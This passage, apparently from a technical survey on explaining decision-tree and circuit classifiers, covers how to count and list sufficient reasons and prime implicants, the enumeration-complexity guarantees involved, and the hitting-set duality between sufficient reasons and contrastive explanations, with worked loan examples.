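  x1 = 1: test x2
            x2 = 0: test y2
                      y2 = 0: reject
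                      y2 = 1: approve
            x2 = 1: test z
                      z = 0: reject
                      z = 1: approve
```

The tree approves the instance in which every feature is 1. Fixing a set of features at 1 guarantees approval exactly when the set contains z, at least one of x1 and y1, and at least one of x2 and y2. If it contained neither x1 nor y1, for example, both could be 0 and the tree would reject. The approval therefore has four sufficient reasons, each with three features.

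A chain of depth k has n = 2k − 1 features and n tests, or 2n + 1 nodes including the leaves. Each extra level adds a pair of features from which a reason must take one, so the number of reasons doubles. The approval therefore has 2^(k−1) = 2^((n−1)/2) sufficient reasons, all of the smallest possible size, k features. With 41 tests, the chain already has 1,048,576 smallest sufficient reasons of 21 features each, and the path through the tree shows only one of them.

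The proposition in the paper gives the number of sufficient reasons as 2^√(n−1), which does not match its proof. For three features the chain has exactly two reasons, but 2^√2 is not a whole number. For large trees the printed formula is far too low, giving about 80 for 41 features.

The chain also has more sufficient reasons than the complete tree with the same number of features. With 63 features, the chain has 2,147,483,648, but its longest paths test 32 features, compared with six in the complete tree.

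All three constructions also apply to OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits. In each tree, every path can test the features in the same fixed order, so merging the leaves into two end nodes turns the tree into an OBDD. OBDDs also allow simpler examples, because the argument about monotone rules and leaves does not apply to graphs with shared nodes. The monotone rule "at least one feature from each of m pairs is 1" has an OBDD with 2m tests, and its approval of the instance in which every feature is 1 has 2^m sufficient reasons.

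### Numbers of reasons in learned trees

These trees were designed to have many reasons, but trees learned from data can have even more. Audemard and colleagues used a standard learning program to train ten trees on each of 90 public datasets, and examined up to 100 instances per tree. They counted the reasons with a program that does not need to list them. The table gives their results for five datasets. The last two consist of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

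| Dataset | Average nodes per tree | Features in at least one reason (median) | Reasons per decision (median) | Reasons per decision (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 1,230 | 16 | 16 | 444 |
| recidivism | 13,829 | 60 | 10,387 | 9,734,080 |
| spambase | 536 | 68 | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 507 | 93.5 | 14,849,376 | 16,922,386,736,640 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 540 | 91 | 7,392,384 | 715,892,613,696,000 |

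Tree size is a poor predictor of the number of reasons. The recidivism trees are more than 25 times as large as the digit trees, but their decisions typically have far fewer reasons. Audemard and colleagues attribute the large numbers of reasons to the gap between how many features occur in at least one reason and how many occur in all of them. For the trees that distinguish 4 from 9, the median reason has 22 features. In the median case, nine features occur in every reason and 91 in at least one, so many different combinations are possible. On a dataset of loans, the median number of features in at least one reason was 226, and the median number of reasons was 459,258,918,095,775.

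One digit in the paper has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues show two of them as images and describe them as very dissimilar, since they differ on many features. A person given one of the two would learn little about the other. For another digit, with 19,115,685 reasons, they report that six features occur in every reason and 94 in at least one, so 88 features appear in some reasons but not all.

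There were far fewer smallest reasons in these experiments than the chain would suggest. For the digits 3 and 8, the median was 32 per decision, compared with almost 15 million sufficient reasons of any size. For the recidivism trees, the median was two. But the worst case does occur in practice to some extent. In three of the 90 datasets, the search reached its limit of 10,000 smallest reasons for some instances, including 16 of the 1,000 instances of the digits 4 and 9.

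The learning program used its default settings, which do not limit tree depth. Trees deliberately kept small may have fewer reasons, although the chain, with 41 tests, shows that a small tree can still have many.

### Why long lists do not settle how hard listing is

Listing every sufficient reason takes at least as many steps as there are reasons. For 100 pairs of features, the tree has 10,199 tests and the rejection has 2^100 reasons. A computer that printed a billion reasons per second would need about 40 trillion years. Hence no algorithm can print the full list in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the instance. This conclusion needs no unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP. The chain extends it to lists of smallest reasons.

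But the computer would spend all that time printing the reasons, because finding them is easy in this example. Each approved instance has exactly two zeros, which identify one of the pairs, and the program then only has to go through the ways of choosing one feature from each pair. This takes a number of steps proportional to m for each reason. The recursion for the complete tree produces its reasons just as directly.

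A fairer standard is output-polynomial time, which allows an algorithm time polynomial in the size of the input plus the size of the full list. Even the crude method of testing every set of features to see whether it is a sufficient reason meets this standard on all three trees. For 20 pairs there are 2^40 sets, which is the square of the number of reasons. For the chain, the number of sets is twice the square of the number of reasons, and for the complete tree it is roughly the cube. The method's running time is polynomial in the length of the list because the list is so long. If there are trees whose sufficient reasons cannot be listed in output-polynomial time, their lists must be short compared with the time needed to find every reason.

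## What counts as efficient listing, and why all prime implicants can be listed efficiently

An output-polynomial algorithm is allowed more time when the list is longer, but it may print nothing until the end of its run. That may be acceptable to an auditor who needs every sufficient reason for a decision, but probably not to a rejected applicant who wants to see two or three reasons and then perhaps a few more. Computer scientists therefore also use two stricter standards. An algorithm can meet one of them, incremental polynomial time, when listing the prime implicants of a dec-DNNF circuit, but the same method fails when the user wants only the sufficient reasons for one decision.

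### Three guarantees for a long list

The technical name for listing is enumeration, and Strozecki (2023), in *Enumeration Complexity*, surveys its standards of efficiency. The three main ones are:

- **Output-polynomial time.** This is the standard introduced above, which limits only the total running time.
- **Incremental polynomial time.** For every k, the algorithm prints the first k items in time polynomial in the input size and k. If there are fewer than k items, it prints them all and stops within that time.
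- **Polynomial delay.** The wait before the first item, between any two items, and between the last item and the end of the run is at most polynomial in the input size, no matter how many items the algorithm has already printed.

Suppose three algorithms with simple polynomial time bounds each list a million items. The first needs at most one millisecond per item. The second needs k² milliseconds for the first k items. The third needs N² milliseconds for a list of N items, with no guarantee about when each item appears.

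| Guarantee | First 100 items | All 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial delay (1 ms per item) | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Incremental polynomial time (k² ms) | 10 seconds | 32 years |
| Output-polynomial time (N² ms) | up to 32 years | 32 years |

The second and third algorithms take equally long to finish, but only the second is useful to someone who stops early.

The guarantees also differ in how a user learns that the list is complete. With the first algorithm, the list is complete if a millisecond passes without a new item. With the second, a user who has k items knows after at most (k + 1)² milliseconds whether there is another. With the third, if the program is still running after k² milliseconds, the list has more than k items, but a user who has seen only k may have to wait much longer for the next one.

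Polynomial delay implies incremental polynomial time, which implies output-polynomial time. A proof that a problem has no output-polynomial algorithm therefore rules out all three guarantees.

Polynomial delay is equivalent to incremental polynomial time with an exponent of 1 on k. Suppose an algorithm finds the first k items within k·p steps, where p depends only on the input, but at irregular intervals. A second program can queue these items and release one every p steps. The queue never runs empty, because the algorithm has found at least k items after k·p steps. The queue may become exponentially long, but Strozecki shows that a more careful construction needs little extra memory.

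With larger exponents, the two guarantees differ if standard assumptions hold. In *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs*, Mary (2026) gives what he believes is the first natural problem that has an incremental polynomial algorithm but none with polynomial delay. The problem is a restricted form of listing minimal hitting sets. His proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that no algorithm for satisfiability is substantially faster than trying all assignments when clauses can be long.

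### Finding one more item

Suppose the items in a listing problem have polynomial size, and a program can decide in polynomial time whether a candidate belongs on the list. Strozecki states that such a problem has an incremental polynomial algorithm exactly when a polynomial-time algorithm can take the input and some known items and either find another item or report that there is none. The running time of this second algorithm may grow polynomially with the number of known items.

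To see why, suppose first that we have an algorithm for finding another item. We call it with an empty list, add the item it returns, and call it again with the longer list. Each call takes time polynomial in the input size and the number of known items, so the first k calls together take time polynomial in the input size and k. When a call finds no further item, the list is complete.

Suppose we have an incremental polynomial algorithm and k known items. We run it for as long as it may need to print k + 1 items. If it prints k + 1 different items, at least one of them is new. If it stops earlier, it has printed the full list, and we can check that list for items we don't already know.

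Prime implicants and sufficient reasons of dec-DNNF circuits both meet the condition on checking. But the search for a further sufficient reason described earlier is too slow, because its bound of n^k tests grows exponentially with k, the number of reasons already known.

An output-polynomial algorithm can also be used to check whether a list is complete. *The Complexity of Maximal Common Subsequence Enumeration* (2025), a paper about patterns shared by several strings, describes running an algorithm with a known time bound for as long as it would need if the known items were the full list. If the algorithm is still running after that time, or has printed something new, the list is incomplete; otherwise it is complete. So if no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a given list is complete, there is no output-polynomial algorithm either. Listing problems are commonly proved hard this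 way.

This argument may show that an item is missing without producing one. Finding a missing item is then a search problem whose answer is guaranteed to exist and is easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a number is another problem of this type, and much encryption relies on it being hard. Strozecki reports that output-polynomial and incremental polynomial time are equivalent if and only if every search problem of this type has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers doubt that they all do, but Strozecki knows of no natural problem that can be solved in output-polynomial time and provably cannot be solved in incremental polynomial time.

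### Building the list from the leaves upwards

De Colnet and Marquis start with an output-polynomial method for listing prime implicants. It processes the circuit from the leaves to the top and stores at each node the prime implicants of the function that node computes. They trace the method for OBDDs to 1991 work by Madre and Coudert and extend it to dec-DNNF circuits.

A leaf labelled with the constant 1 has one prime implicant, the empty term. A leaf labelled 0 has none, and a leaf labelled with a literal has only that literal.

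At an AND node with two inputs, the program combines every prime implicant of one input with every prime implicant of the other. If the inputs have 3 and 5 prime implicants, the node has 15. The inputs share no variables, so each part of a combined term has to force its own input to be true, and none of its literals is unnecessary. The program can split an AND node with more than two inputs into several nodes with two.

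Decision nodes take more work. Suppose a node tests x and leads to the function f0 if x is 0 and to f1 if x is 1. Its prime implicants fall into three groups:

1. ¬x ∧ t, where t is a prime implicant of f0 that does not force f1.
2. x ∧ t, where t is a prime implicant of f1 that does not force f0.
3. The prime implicants of f0 ∧ f1.

A term that contains neither x nor ¬x must force both f0 and f1, which gives the third group. A term that contains x needs to force only f1, but if the rest of the term also forced f0, the literal x would be unnecessary, so the second group excludes this case. The same reasoning gives the first group, with ¬x in place of x and f0 and f1 swapped. The rule "if x1 then x3 else x2" has one prime implicant in each group: ¬x1 ∧ x2, x1 ∧ x3 and x2 ∧ x3.

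To compute the third group, the program combines every prime implicant of f0 with every prime implicant of f1. The two functions may share variables, so it then discards combinations that contradict themselves and those that contain another combination. The root of the loan tree shows the effect. It tests x2, and its branches compute

f0 = x1 ∧ x4 and f1 = x4 ∧ (x1 ∨ x3).

The only prime implicant of f0 is x1 ∧ x4. The prime implicants of f1 are x1 ∧ x4 and x3 ∧ x4. The first group is empty because x1 ∧ x4 also forces f1. The second group contains x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4, since x3 ∧ x4 does not force f0. For the third group, the program forms x1 ∧ x4 and x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4, then discards the longer term because it contains the shorter one. The loan rule therefore has two prime implicants, x1 ∧ x4 and x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4.

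### Why the stored lists stay short

Bottom-up methods often fail because they build intermediate results far larger than the final one. This can't happen when listing the prime implicants of a dec-DNNF circuit bottom-up, because no stored list is longer than the final list.

At a decision node on x, each prime implicant t of f0 gives a prime implicant of the node, which is t itself if t also implies f1 and ¬x ∧ t otherwise. Different terms give different prime implicants, because deleting ¬x, if it is present, recovers t. The node therefore has at least as many prime implicants as f0, and by the same argument at least as many as f1.

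At an AND node, the number of prime implicants is the product of its two inputs' numbers. The product is at least as large as either number unless one of them is zero. The program avoids that case by first replacing every node that can never output 1 with the constant 0.

If the circuit has N prime implicants, each stored list therefore has at most N terms, and combining two lists produces at most N² terms before the program discards any. The program computes each node's list only once, even if several nodes share it. The total time is polynomial in the size of the circuit plus N.

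N can be enormous. De Colnet and Marquis cite a proof that some functions of n features have on the order of 3^n/n prime implicants, which for large n is far more than the 2^n instances. Parity is a simpler example. Any term that forces parity to be 1 must fix every feature, since changing an unfixed feature would change the parity. Each prime implicant therefore describes a single approved instance, and parity on n features has 2^(n−1) of them, although its OBDD has only 2n − 1 tests.

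Parity also shows why the method needs decision nodes. De Colnet considers a d-DNNF circuit whose top node is an OR node with two inputs. The first outputs 1 if y is 1 and an even number of n other features are 1, and the second outputs 1 if y is 1 and an odd number are. The two inputs are never 1 together, as d-DNNF circuits require. The OR node computes y, which has one prime implicant, but each input has 2^(n−1). The OR node does not test a variable that would distinguish one input's terms from the other's, so none of them is a prime implicant of the whole circuit. De Colnet leaves open whether some other method could list the prime implicants of d-DNNF circuits in output-polynomial time.

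The method also covers rejections, whose reasons are prime implicants of ¬f. For a decision tree or an OBDD, a program can swap the two decisions at the leaves and proceed as before. De Colnet notes that nobody knows whether every dec-DNNF circuit can be turned into one for the opposite function in polynomial time, but the method does not need such a circuit. An AND node outputs 0 as soon as one input does, so the terms that minimally force it to 0 are the terms that minimally force either input to 0. At a decision node, the three groups are formed as before, with ¬f0 and ¬f1 in place of f0 and f1. The loan circuit has three prime implicants for rejections. The input x4 contributes ¬x4, and the decision node on x1 contributes ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2 and ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3.

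### Searching for a missing prime implicant

The bottom-up method outputs none of the circuit's own prime implicants until it reaches the top node. To get the stronger guarantee, we need a way to find another prime implicant when some are already known.

De Colnet first adapts the bottom-up method to test whether a list is complete. The test counts the prime implicants at each node and stops as soon as a node has more than the known list. Since no node has more prime implicants than the whole circuit, the known list must then be incomplete. This test is fast, but it does not always show how to find a missing term, because that node's prime implicants may all occur inside known ones already.

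The solution of de Colnet and Marquis runs in the opposite direction. It assumes that the known list is complete, works out from the top downwards what the list at each lower node would then be, and looks for a contradiction. The list at a node determines the lists below it as follows:

- At an AND node, the program cuts every term into the part that uses the first input's variables and the part that uses the second's. Each input receives its own parts.
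- At a decision node on x, the branch for 0 receives t for every term ¬x ∧ t in the list. It also receives those terms without x that are prime implicants of f0. The branch for 1 receives its terms in the same way.

Every term passed down to a node is a prime implicant of that node, so these lists may omit some prime implicants but contain no incorrect terms. None of them is longer than the original list.

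The program can find a contradiction in two ways. First, it may reach a node that can output 1 but has received an empty list. Every such node has at least one prime implicant, and the greedy algorithm finds one. Second, both lists below a node may be complete, but combining them by the bottom-up rules may yield a term missing from the node's own list. That term is a prime implicant of the node. If the program finds no contradiction, the known list is complete.

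To turn the missing term at the lower node into a prime implicant of the whole circuit, the program follows its path back to the top, extending the term as it goes. At an AND node, it adds any prime implicant of the other input, which the greedy algorithm can find. At a decision node, it adds the literal for the branch it came from, unless the term is already an implicant of the other branch too. Each step produces a prime implicant of the higher node that is missing from that node's list. If it were on the list, the rules for passing terms down would have put the term it was built from on the lower node's list.

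Take the loan circuit, in which the decision node on x1 leads to the constant 1 if x1 is 1 and to x2 ∧ x3 otherwise. Suppose we know only the prime implicant x1 ∧ x4. The search goes as follows:

1. The AND node hands x4 to its first input, whose list is then complete, and x1 to the decision node.
2. The decision node hands the empty term to the branch for 1, which is also complete. The branch for 0 receives nothing.
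3. That branch computes x2 ∧ x3, which can be 1, so its list should not be empty. The greedy algorithm returns x2 ∧ x3.
4. Back at the decision node, x2 ∧ x3 also forces the other branch, the constant 1. The literal ¬x1 is therefore unnecessary.
5. At the AND node, the program adds x4 and obtains x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4, the second prime implicant.

If we run the search again with both terms, every node receives a complete list and every combination is present, so the program reports that there are no more.

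The rule "if x1 then x3 else x2" shows the other kind of contradiction. If we know ¬x1 ∧ x2 and x1 ∧ x3, the lists for the two branches contain x2 and x3 respectively, and both are complete. But these two terms combine to x2 ∧ x3, the third prime implicant, which is not in the known list.

In circuits with shared nodes, the search may reach the same node many times by different paths. To avoid repeating work, the program records the number of a node's prime implicants once it has found the list to be complete. On later visits, it only compares the number of terms received with the recorded number. Every term received is a prime implicant, so a list of the right length must be complete.

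The whole search takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the number of known terms. By the test for incremental polynomial time, a program can therefore list all prime implicants of a dec-DNNF circuit, decision tree or OBDD in incremental polynomial time.

De Colnet is cautious about the practical value of this result. He thinks it unlikely that the time to list the first k prime implicants grows more slowly than k², and he leaves the best exponent open. To him, the problems that are tractable in practice seem to be those with an exponent of 1, which is equivalent to polynomial delay. Applications such as database queries often have a stricter requirement, that the delay not depend on the size of the input after preprocessing.

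### Filtering all prime implicants

One way to find the sufficient reasons for an approval is to list all prime implicants of f and keep those that agree with the instance. The result is correct, but the running time depends on the total number of prime implicants, which may be far larger than the number that agree.

The difference is very large for parity. With 20 features, parity has 524,288 prime implicants, but an approved instance agrees with only one of them, so its approval has exactly one sufficient reason, which contains all 20 features. With 100 features, the OBDD has only 199 tests, but a program that checked a billion prime implicants per second against the instance could need about 20 trillion years to finish. An output-polynomial algorithm for sufficient reasons would have to finish in time polynomial in the combined size of the 199-test OBDD and a list of one reason.

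Incremental polynomial time does not help here. It guarantees that prime implicants keep appearing, but the one that agrees with the instance may come last. Even if it comes first, the filter must check all the others before it can report that the list is complete.

There is nothing difficult about the parity example itself, because every feature is necessary and no other reason can exist.

Filtering is unreliable for listing problems in general. Strozecki proves that if P ≠ NP, there are pairs of sets that can each be listed with polynomial delay but whose intersection cannot be listed in output-polynomial time. His example uses Horn formulas, in which every clause has at most one unnegated literal, and affine formulas, which are systems of parity equations. A program can list the satisfying assignments of either kind with polynomial delay, but deciding whether a Horn formula and an affine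 formula share a satisfying assignment is NP-complete. So although listing all prime implicants is easy and listing all terms that agree with an instance is trivial, listing the terms that are both may still be hard.

### Filtering at every node

A better idea is to filter earlier. The program can work from the leaves upwards and discard at every node the terms that disagree with the instance. De Colnet and Marquis show that the bottom-up rules still give the correct result. At an AND node, the program again combines each sufficient reason for one input with each for the other. At a decision node on x, suppose the instance has x = 1. The group of terms with ¬x disappears, and two groups remain:

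1. x ∧ t, where t is a sufficient reason for f1 that does not force f0.
2. The sufficient reasons for f0 ∧ f1.

If the instance has x = 0, the roles of the branches are exchanged.

This works well for parity because every node computes either the parity of the remaining features or its opposite. Only one of these two functions is true for the instance's remaining values, so each node has at most one term that agrees with the instance.

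The method loses the guarantee that stored lists are never longer than the final one. That guarantee relied on every prime implicant of a branch surviving in some form. This still holds on the branch that the instance takes, where a sufficient reason t for f1 survives either as t or as x ∧ t, and both agree with the instance. But on the other branch, a sufficient reason t for f0 that does not imply f1 survives only as ¬x ∧ t, which disagrees with the instance, so the program has to discard it. De Colnet and Marquis give a small circuit in which a node has one sufficient reason and the branch not taken has two.

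The loss can be exponential. Take m pairs of features, (y1, z1) to (ym, zm), and one further feature x. Define

g = (y1 ∨ z1) ∧ … ∧ (ym ∨ zm),

h = y1 ∧ z1 ∧ … ∧ ym ∧ zm,

f = "if x then h else g".

The instance has the value 1 for every feature, so all three functions approve it. The rule g from earlier has 2^m sufficient reasons, one for each way of picking one feature from every pair. A term needs all 2m features to force h, so h has only one sufficient reason.

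Every sufficient reason for the approval by f must include every yi and zi, because x is 1 in the instance, so f has the same value as h, and changing any of these features to 0 makes f reject. If all 2m of them are 1, both g and h approve, so f approves whatever the value of x. The approval therefore has exactly one sufficient reason, which consists of all the features except x.

An OBDD for f that tests x first needs at most 4m + 1 tests, with one for x, 2m for g and 2m for h. For m = 20, this is at most 81 tests, but the bottom-up method stores 1,048,576 sufficient reasons for g. At the node for x, it combines each of them with the single reason for h. The reason for h already contains all the features, so every combination is the same term and the resulting list contains only that term.

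This example does not fit into a small decision tree, because g is monotone and any tree for it needs at least 2^m approving leaves. But we can replace g with the chain described earlier. With 41 features, the chain has 1,048,576 sufficient reasons for approving the instance with all ones. Let h be the conjunction of the same 41 features, and let x again choose between the two. The resulting tree has 83 tests. By the same argument as before, it has only one sufficient reason for approving the instance with all ones, but the method still stores all 1,048,576 reasons for the chain. The failure therefore affects decision trees as well as OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits. Monotone classifiers are an exception, because a program can simplify the circuit so that its prime implicants are exactly the sufficient reasons for a given decision.

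### A failed method is not a hardness proof

The bottom-up method fails on these examples, but their sufficient reasons are easy to list in other ways. In each example, the necessary features are easy to find and together guarantee the decision, so they form the only sufficient reason.

Even the bottom-up method succeeds on f if the OBDD tests x last instead of first. This second diagram represents the same function and is about as small as the first, but the method never stores more than one term per node. On the instance's own path, where every feature tested so far is 1, each node's list has exactly one term. At any other node, some tested feature is 0, so h must be 0 and f can be 1 only if x is 0. Since the instance has x = 1, no term that agrees with it can force approval from such a node, and the node's list is empty.

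The million stored terms thus result from the order in which the first diagram tests its features. Other functions might produce too many terms under any order, but a cleverer algorithm might still handle them. Proving that listing sufficient reasons is hard requires ruling out every algorithm. De Colnet and Marquis approached this with a reduction showing that any output-polynomial algorithm for listing sufficient reasons would also give one for listing minimal hitting sets.

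## Sufficient reasons as minimal hitting sets

A sufficient reason explains why the bank rejected an applicant, but the applicant may care more about what would have led to an approval, which a contrastive explanation describes. A complete list of either kind of explanation determines the complete list of the other. For decision trees, the contrastive explanations are easy to list, but computing the sufficient reasons from them is hard.

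### Contrastive explanations

A set of features can change a decision if some instance that differs from the original only on those features gets the other decision. A contrastive explanation is a set that can change the decision but has no proper subset that can. Every feature in it must change, since otherwise a smaller set would be enough. With Boolean features, each contrastive explanation therefore corresponds to one other instance, obtained by flipping all the features in the explanation.

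The approval of applicant 1111 has three contrastive explanations:

- {x4}: without the clean record, the applicant becomes 1110, and the bank rejects.
- {x1, x2}: without income and savings, the applicant becomes 0011, and the bank rejects.
- {x1, x3}: without income and a guarantor, the applicant becomes 0101, and the bank rejects.

The minimal changes that would reverse the rejection of applicant 0101 are {x1} and {x3}, because either an income or a guarantor would have been enough for approval. The only sufficient reason for the rejection is {x1, x3}.

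Contrastive explanations can reveal what a classifier relies on. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from images generated by a neural network. When they explained its decision on a real 6, they found that changing a single pixel, even one at the edge of the image, was often enough to turn "real" into "fake". The classifier had learned to use a flaw in the generated images, which often had a few grey pixels at the edge, while real ones rarely did.

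### Hypergraphs and hitting sets

A hypergraph consists of a finite set and a family of its subsets, called hyperedges. An ordinary graph is a hypergraph whose hyperedges all have two elements. A hitting set contains at least one element of every hyperedge, and it is minimal if removing any of its elements would make it miss some hyperedge. Minimal hitting sets are also called minimal transversals, and listing all of them is called dualization.

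In the loan example, the elements are the four features, and the hyperedges are the three contrastive explanations for 1111: {x4}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Every hitting set must contain x4. Since x1 hits the other two hyperedges, {x1, x4} is a hitting set. A hitting set without x1 needs both x2 and x3, which gives {x2, x3, x4}. The set {x1, x2, x4} also hits every hyperedge, but it is not minimal because x2 can be removed. The hypergraph therefore has two minimal hitting sets, which are exactly the two sufficient reasons for approving 1111.

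If one hyperedge contains another, deleting the larger one doesn't change the hitting sets, because any set that hits the smaller one also hits the larger. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, call a hypergraph reduced if no hyperedge contains another. A program can reduce any hypergraph in polynomial time by comparing its hyperedges in pairs and deleting any that contains another.

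### Why each list determines the other

The match in the loan example holds for every decision of every classifier. The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

The proof uses an observation that Izza and colleagues state as a separate proposition: a set S of features forces the decision exactly when the features outside S cannot change it. Both conditions mean that every instance with the same values on S gets the same decision. The first half of the duality follows in three steps:

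1. Suppose S does not force the decision. Then the features outside S can change it, and some minimal part of them is a contrastive explanation. S contains none of its features, so S is not a hitting set.
2. Suppose S is not a hitting set. Then some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside S. Flipping its features changes the decision and leaves S as it was, so S does not force the decision.
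3. The sets that force the decision are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. The minimal sets that force the decision are the sufficient reasons, so these are the minimal hitting sets.

Changing the values of the features in a set Y can change the decision exactly when the remaining features do not force it, that is, when they contain no sufficient reason. This happens exactly when Y shares a feature with every sufficient reason. The minimal sets that can change the decision are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

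The earlier search for a third reason for 1111 already used this half. It picked one feature from each of the two known reasons, in all six ways, and deleted the picked features each time. The minimal deleted sets are {x4}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which are the three contrastive explanations.

Ignatiev and colleagues derived the duality from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis. They treat the values in the instance as constraints and add the requirement that the decision be different, which contradicts those values. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of values that still contradicts the requirement. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of values whose removal resolves the contradiction. Reiter's results imply that the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

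Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe an applicant named Luna, whom a college admission model accepts. Luna is from a rich hometown and has work experience, good grades and a pass in the entrance exam. This is not her first application. The decision has four contrastive explanations and four sufficient reasons:

| Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
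|---|---|
| hometown | hometown, exam, grades |
| exam, grades | hometown, exam, experience |
| exam, experience | hometown, exam, earlier application |
| earlier application, grades, experience | hometown, grades, experience |

Every set on the left shares a feature with every set on the right. The first contrastive explanation shows that the model would have rejected Luna if she had come from a different kind of hometown, so Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased.

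The same features occur in both columns, and Izza and colleagues point out that this is always true. Suppose a sufficient reason R contains a feature i. Because R is a minimal hitting set, it would miss some contrastive explanation without i, so that explanation must contain i. The same argument works with the two kinds of explanation exchanged. An auditor who only wants to know whether hometown occurs in any sufficient reason can therefore look through the contrastive explanations instead.

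The duality holds only if a change to any other decision counts. This makes no difference for Boolean classifiers, which have only two decisions. With three or more, a user may ask which changes would lead to a particular decision, and Ignatiev and colleagues note that the duality does not cover such questions. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have both an income and a guarantor, rejects those who have only an income, and refers everyone else to a manager. For an approved applicant, the only minimal change that leads to rejection is losing the guarantor, so the only minimal hitting set contains just the guarantor. But having a guarantor is not sufficient for approval, because the bank would refer an applicant who had a guarantor but no income.

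### From a decision tree to a hypergraph

To list the contrastive explanations of a tree's decision, a program goes through the leaves with the opposite decision. For each of them, it collects the features on the path whose values differ from those in the instance. It then keeps only the minimal sets. For applicant 1111, the loan tree has five rejecting leaves:

| Path to the rejecting leaf | Features with a different value in 1111 |
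|---|---|
| x2 = 0, x1 = 0 | {x1, x2} |
| x2 = 0, x1 = 1, x4 = 0 | {x2, x4} |
| x2 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | {x4} |
| x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x1 = 0 | {x1, x3} |
| x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x1 = 1, x4 = 0 | {x3, x4} |

The sets {x2, x4} and {x3, x4} contain {x4}, so the program drops them. The three sets that remain are the contrastive explanations.

This works for every tree. If D is the set of features collected from the path to a leaf with the opposite decision, flipping exactly those features sends the instance to that leaf, so D can change the decision. Conversely, any instance with the opposite decision reaches some such leaf, so it differs from the original instance on every feature collected there. A set of features can therefore change the decision exactly when it contains a collected set, and the minimal collected sets are the contrastive explanations.

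Trees that compute the same function can produce different collected sets, but the minimal sets are always the same. Audemard and colleagues use a tree that identifies a type of orchid from four features. It computes the same function as the loan rule but has seven rejecting leaves instead of five. Their method collects seven sets for 1111, and the same three minimal sets remain.

In De Colnet and Marquis's formulation, each collected set becomes a clause, and the sufficient reasons are the prime implicants of the resulting CNF. For 1111, the three minimal sets give x4 ∧ (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∨ x3). This is the loan rule itself, because the rule is monotone and every feature of the instance is 1. For other rules and instances, the formula generally differs from the classifier, but it is always monotone in the literals of the instance.

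If the tree has n features and L leaves with the opposite decision, collecting the sets takes at most about L·n steps, and comparing them in pairs takes about L²·n. A tree's decision therefore has at most L contrastive explanations, and an algorithm can list them all in polynomial time. The chain with 41 features has 21 rejecting leaves. It approves the instance in which every feature is 1, and this decision has 21 contrastive explanations, one for each of the 20 pairs and one for the last feature, but 1,048,576 sufficient reasons.

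The trees that Audemard and colleagues trained show similar differences. No decision they examined for the digits 4 and 9 had more than 106 contrastive explanations, and the median on the loan dataset was 157. But the numbers of sufficient reasons reached hundreds of trillions in both cases.

The limit of one contrastive explanation per leaf applies only to single trees. For other classifiers, contrastive explanations may outnumber sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues listed both for ensembles of small trees trained on six datasets. On all six, decisions had more contrastive explanations than sufficient reasons on average. On the German dataset, for example, the averages were 66.8 and 59.2.

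The translation lets any dualization algorithm list the sufficient reasons of a decision tree. *On Explaining Decision Trees*, an earlier paper by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, also reduces listing a tree's sufficient reasons to listing minimal hitting sets. This reduction alone does not show that the task is hard, because an easy problem can also be translated into a hard one. A proof of hardness has to turn an arbitrary hypergraph into a tree.

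### From a hypergraph to a decision tree

De Colnet and Marquis give such a construction, adapted from a 1993 proof by Kavvadias, Papadimitriou and Sideri. It starts from a hypergraph with n elements and m nonempty hyperedges, and uses one feature for each element. For each hyperedge, the classifier approves the instance that has 0 on the hyperedge and 1 everywhere else. It rejects all other instances, including the one in which every feature is 1. The sufficient reasons for rejecting that instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the hypergraph. The tree described earlier for m pairs of features is the special case in which the hyperedges are the pairs.

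To prove this, fix the features in a set S at 1. This forces the rejection exactly when no approved instance is 1 on all of S. The approved instance for a hyperedge H is 0 exactly on H, so it is 1 on all of S exactly when S and H are disjoint. Fixing S therefore forces the rejection exactly when S intersects every hyperedge, that is, when S is a hitting set. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that force the rejection, so they are the minimal hitting sets.

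A program can build the tree in the same way as the tree for m pairs, testing the features in a fixed order and rejecting as soon as no approved instance is left. Each of the m approved instances has a path of n tests, so the tree has at most n·m tests, and building it takes polynomial time.

For the hyperedges {x4}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, the approved instances are 1110, 0011 and 0101, and the tree is:

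```
test x1
  x1 = 0: test x2
            x2 = 0: test x3
                      x3 = 0: reject
                      x3 = 1: test x4
                                x4 = 0: reject
                                x4 = 1: approve
            x2 = 1: test x3
                      x3 = 0: test x4
                                x4 = 0: reject
                                x4 = 1: approve
                      x3 = 1: reject
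  x1 = 1: test x2
            x2 = 0: reject
            x2 = 1: test x3
                      x3 = 0: reject
                      x3 = 1: test x4
                                x4 = 0: approve
                                x4 = 1: reject
```

It has 9 tests, below the bound of 12. The term x1 ∧ x4 forces rejection, because 1110 is the only approved instance with x1 = 1 and it has x4 = 0. The term x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 also forces rejection, because each approved instance has a 0 on one of these three features. Neither term still forces rejection if a literal is dropped, so {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4} are sufficient reasons, and they are the only ones.

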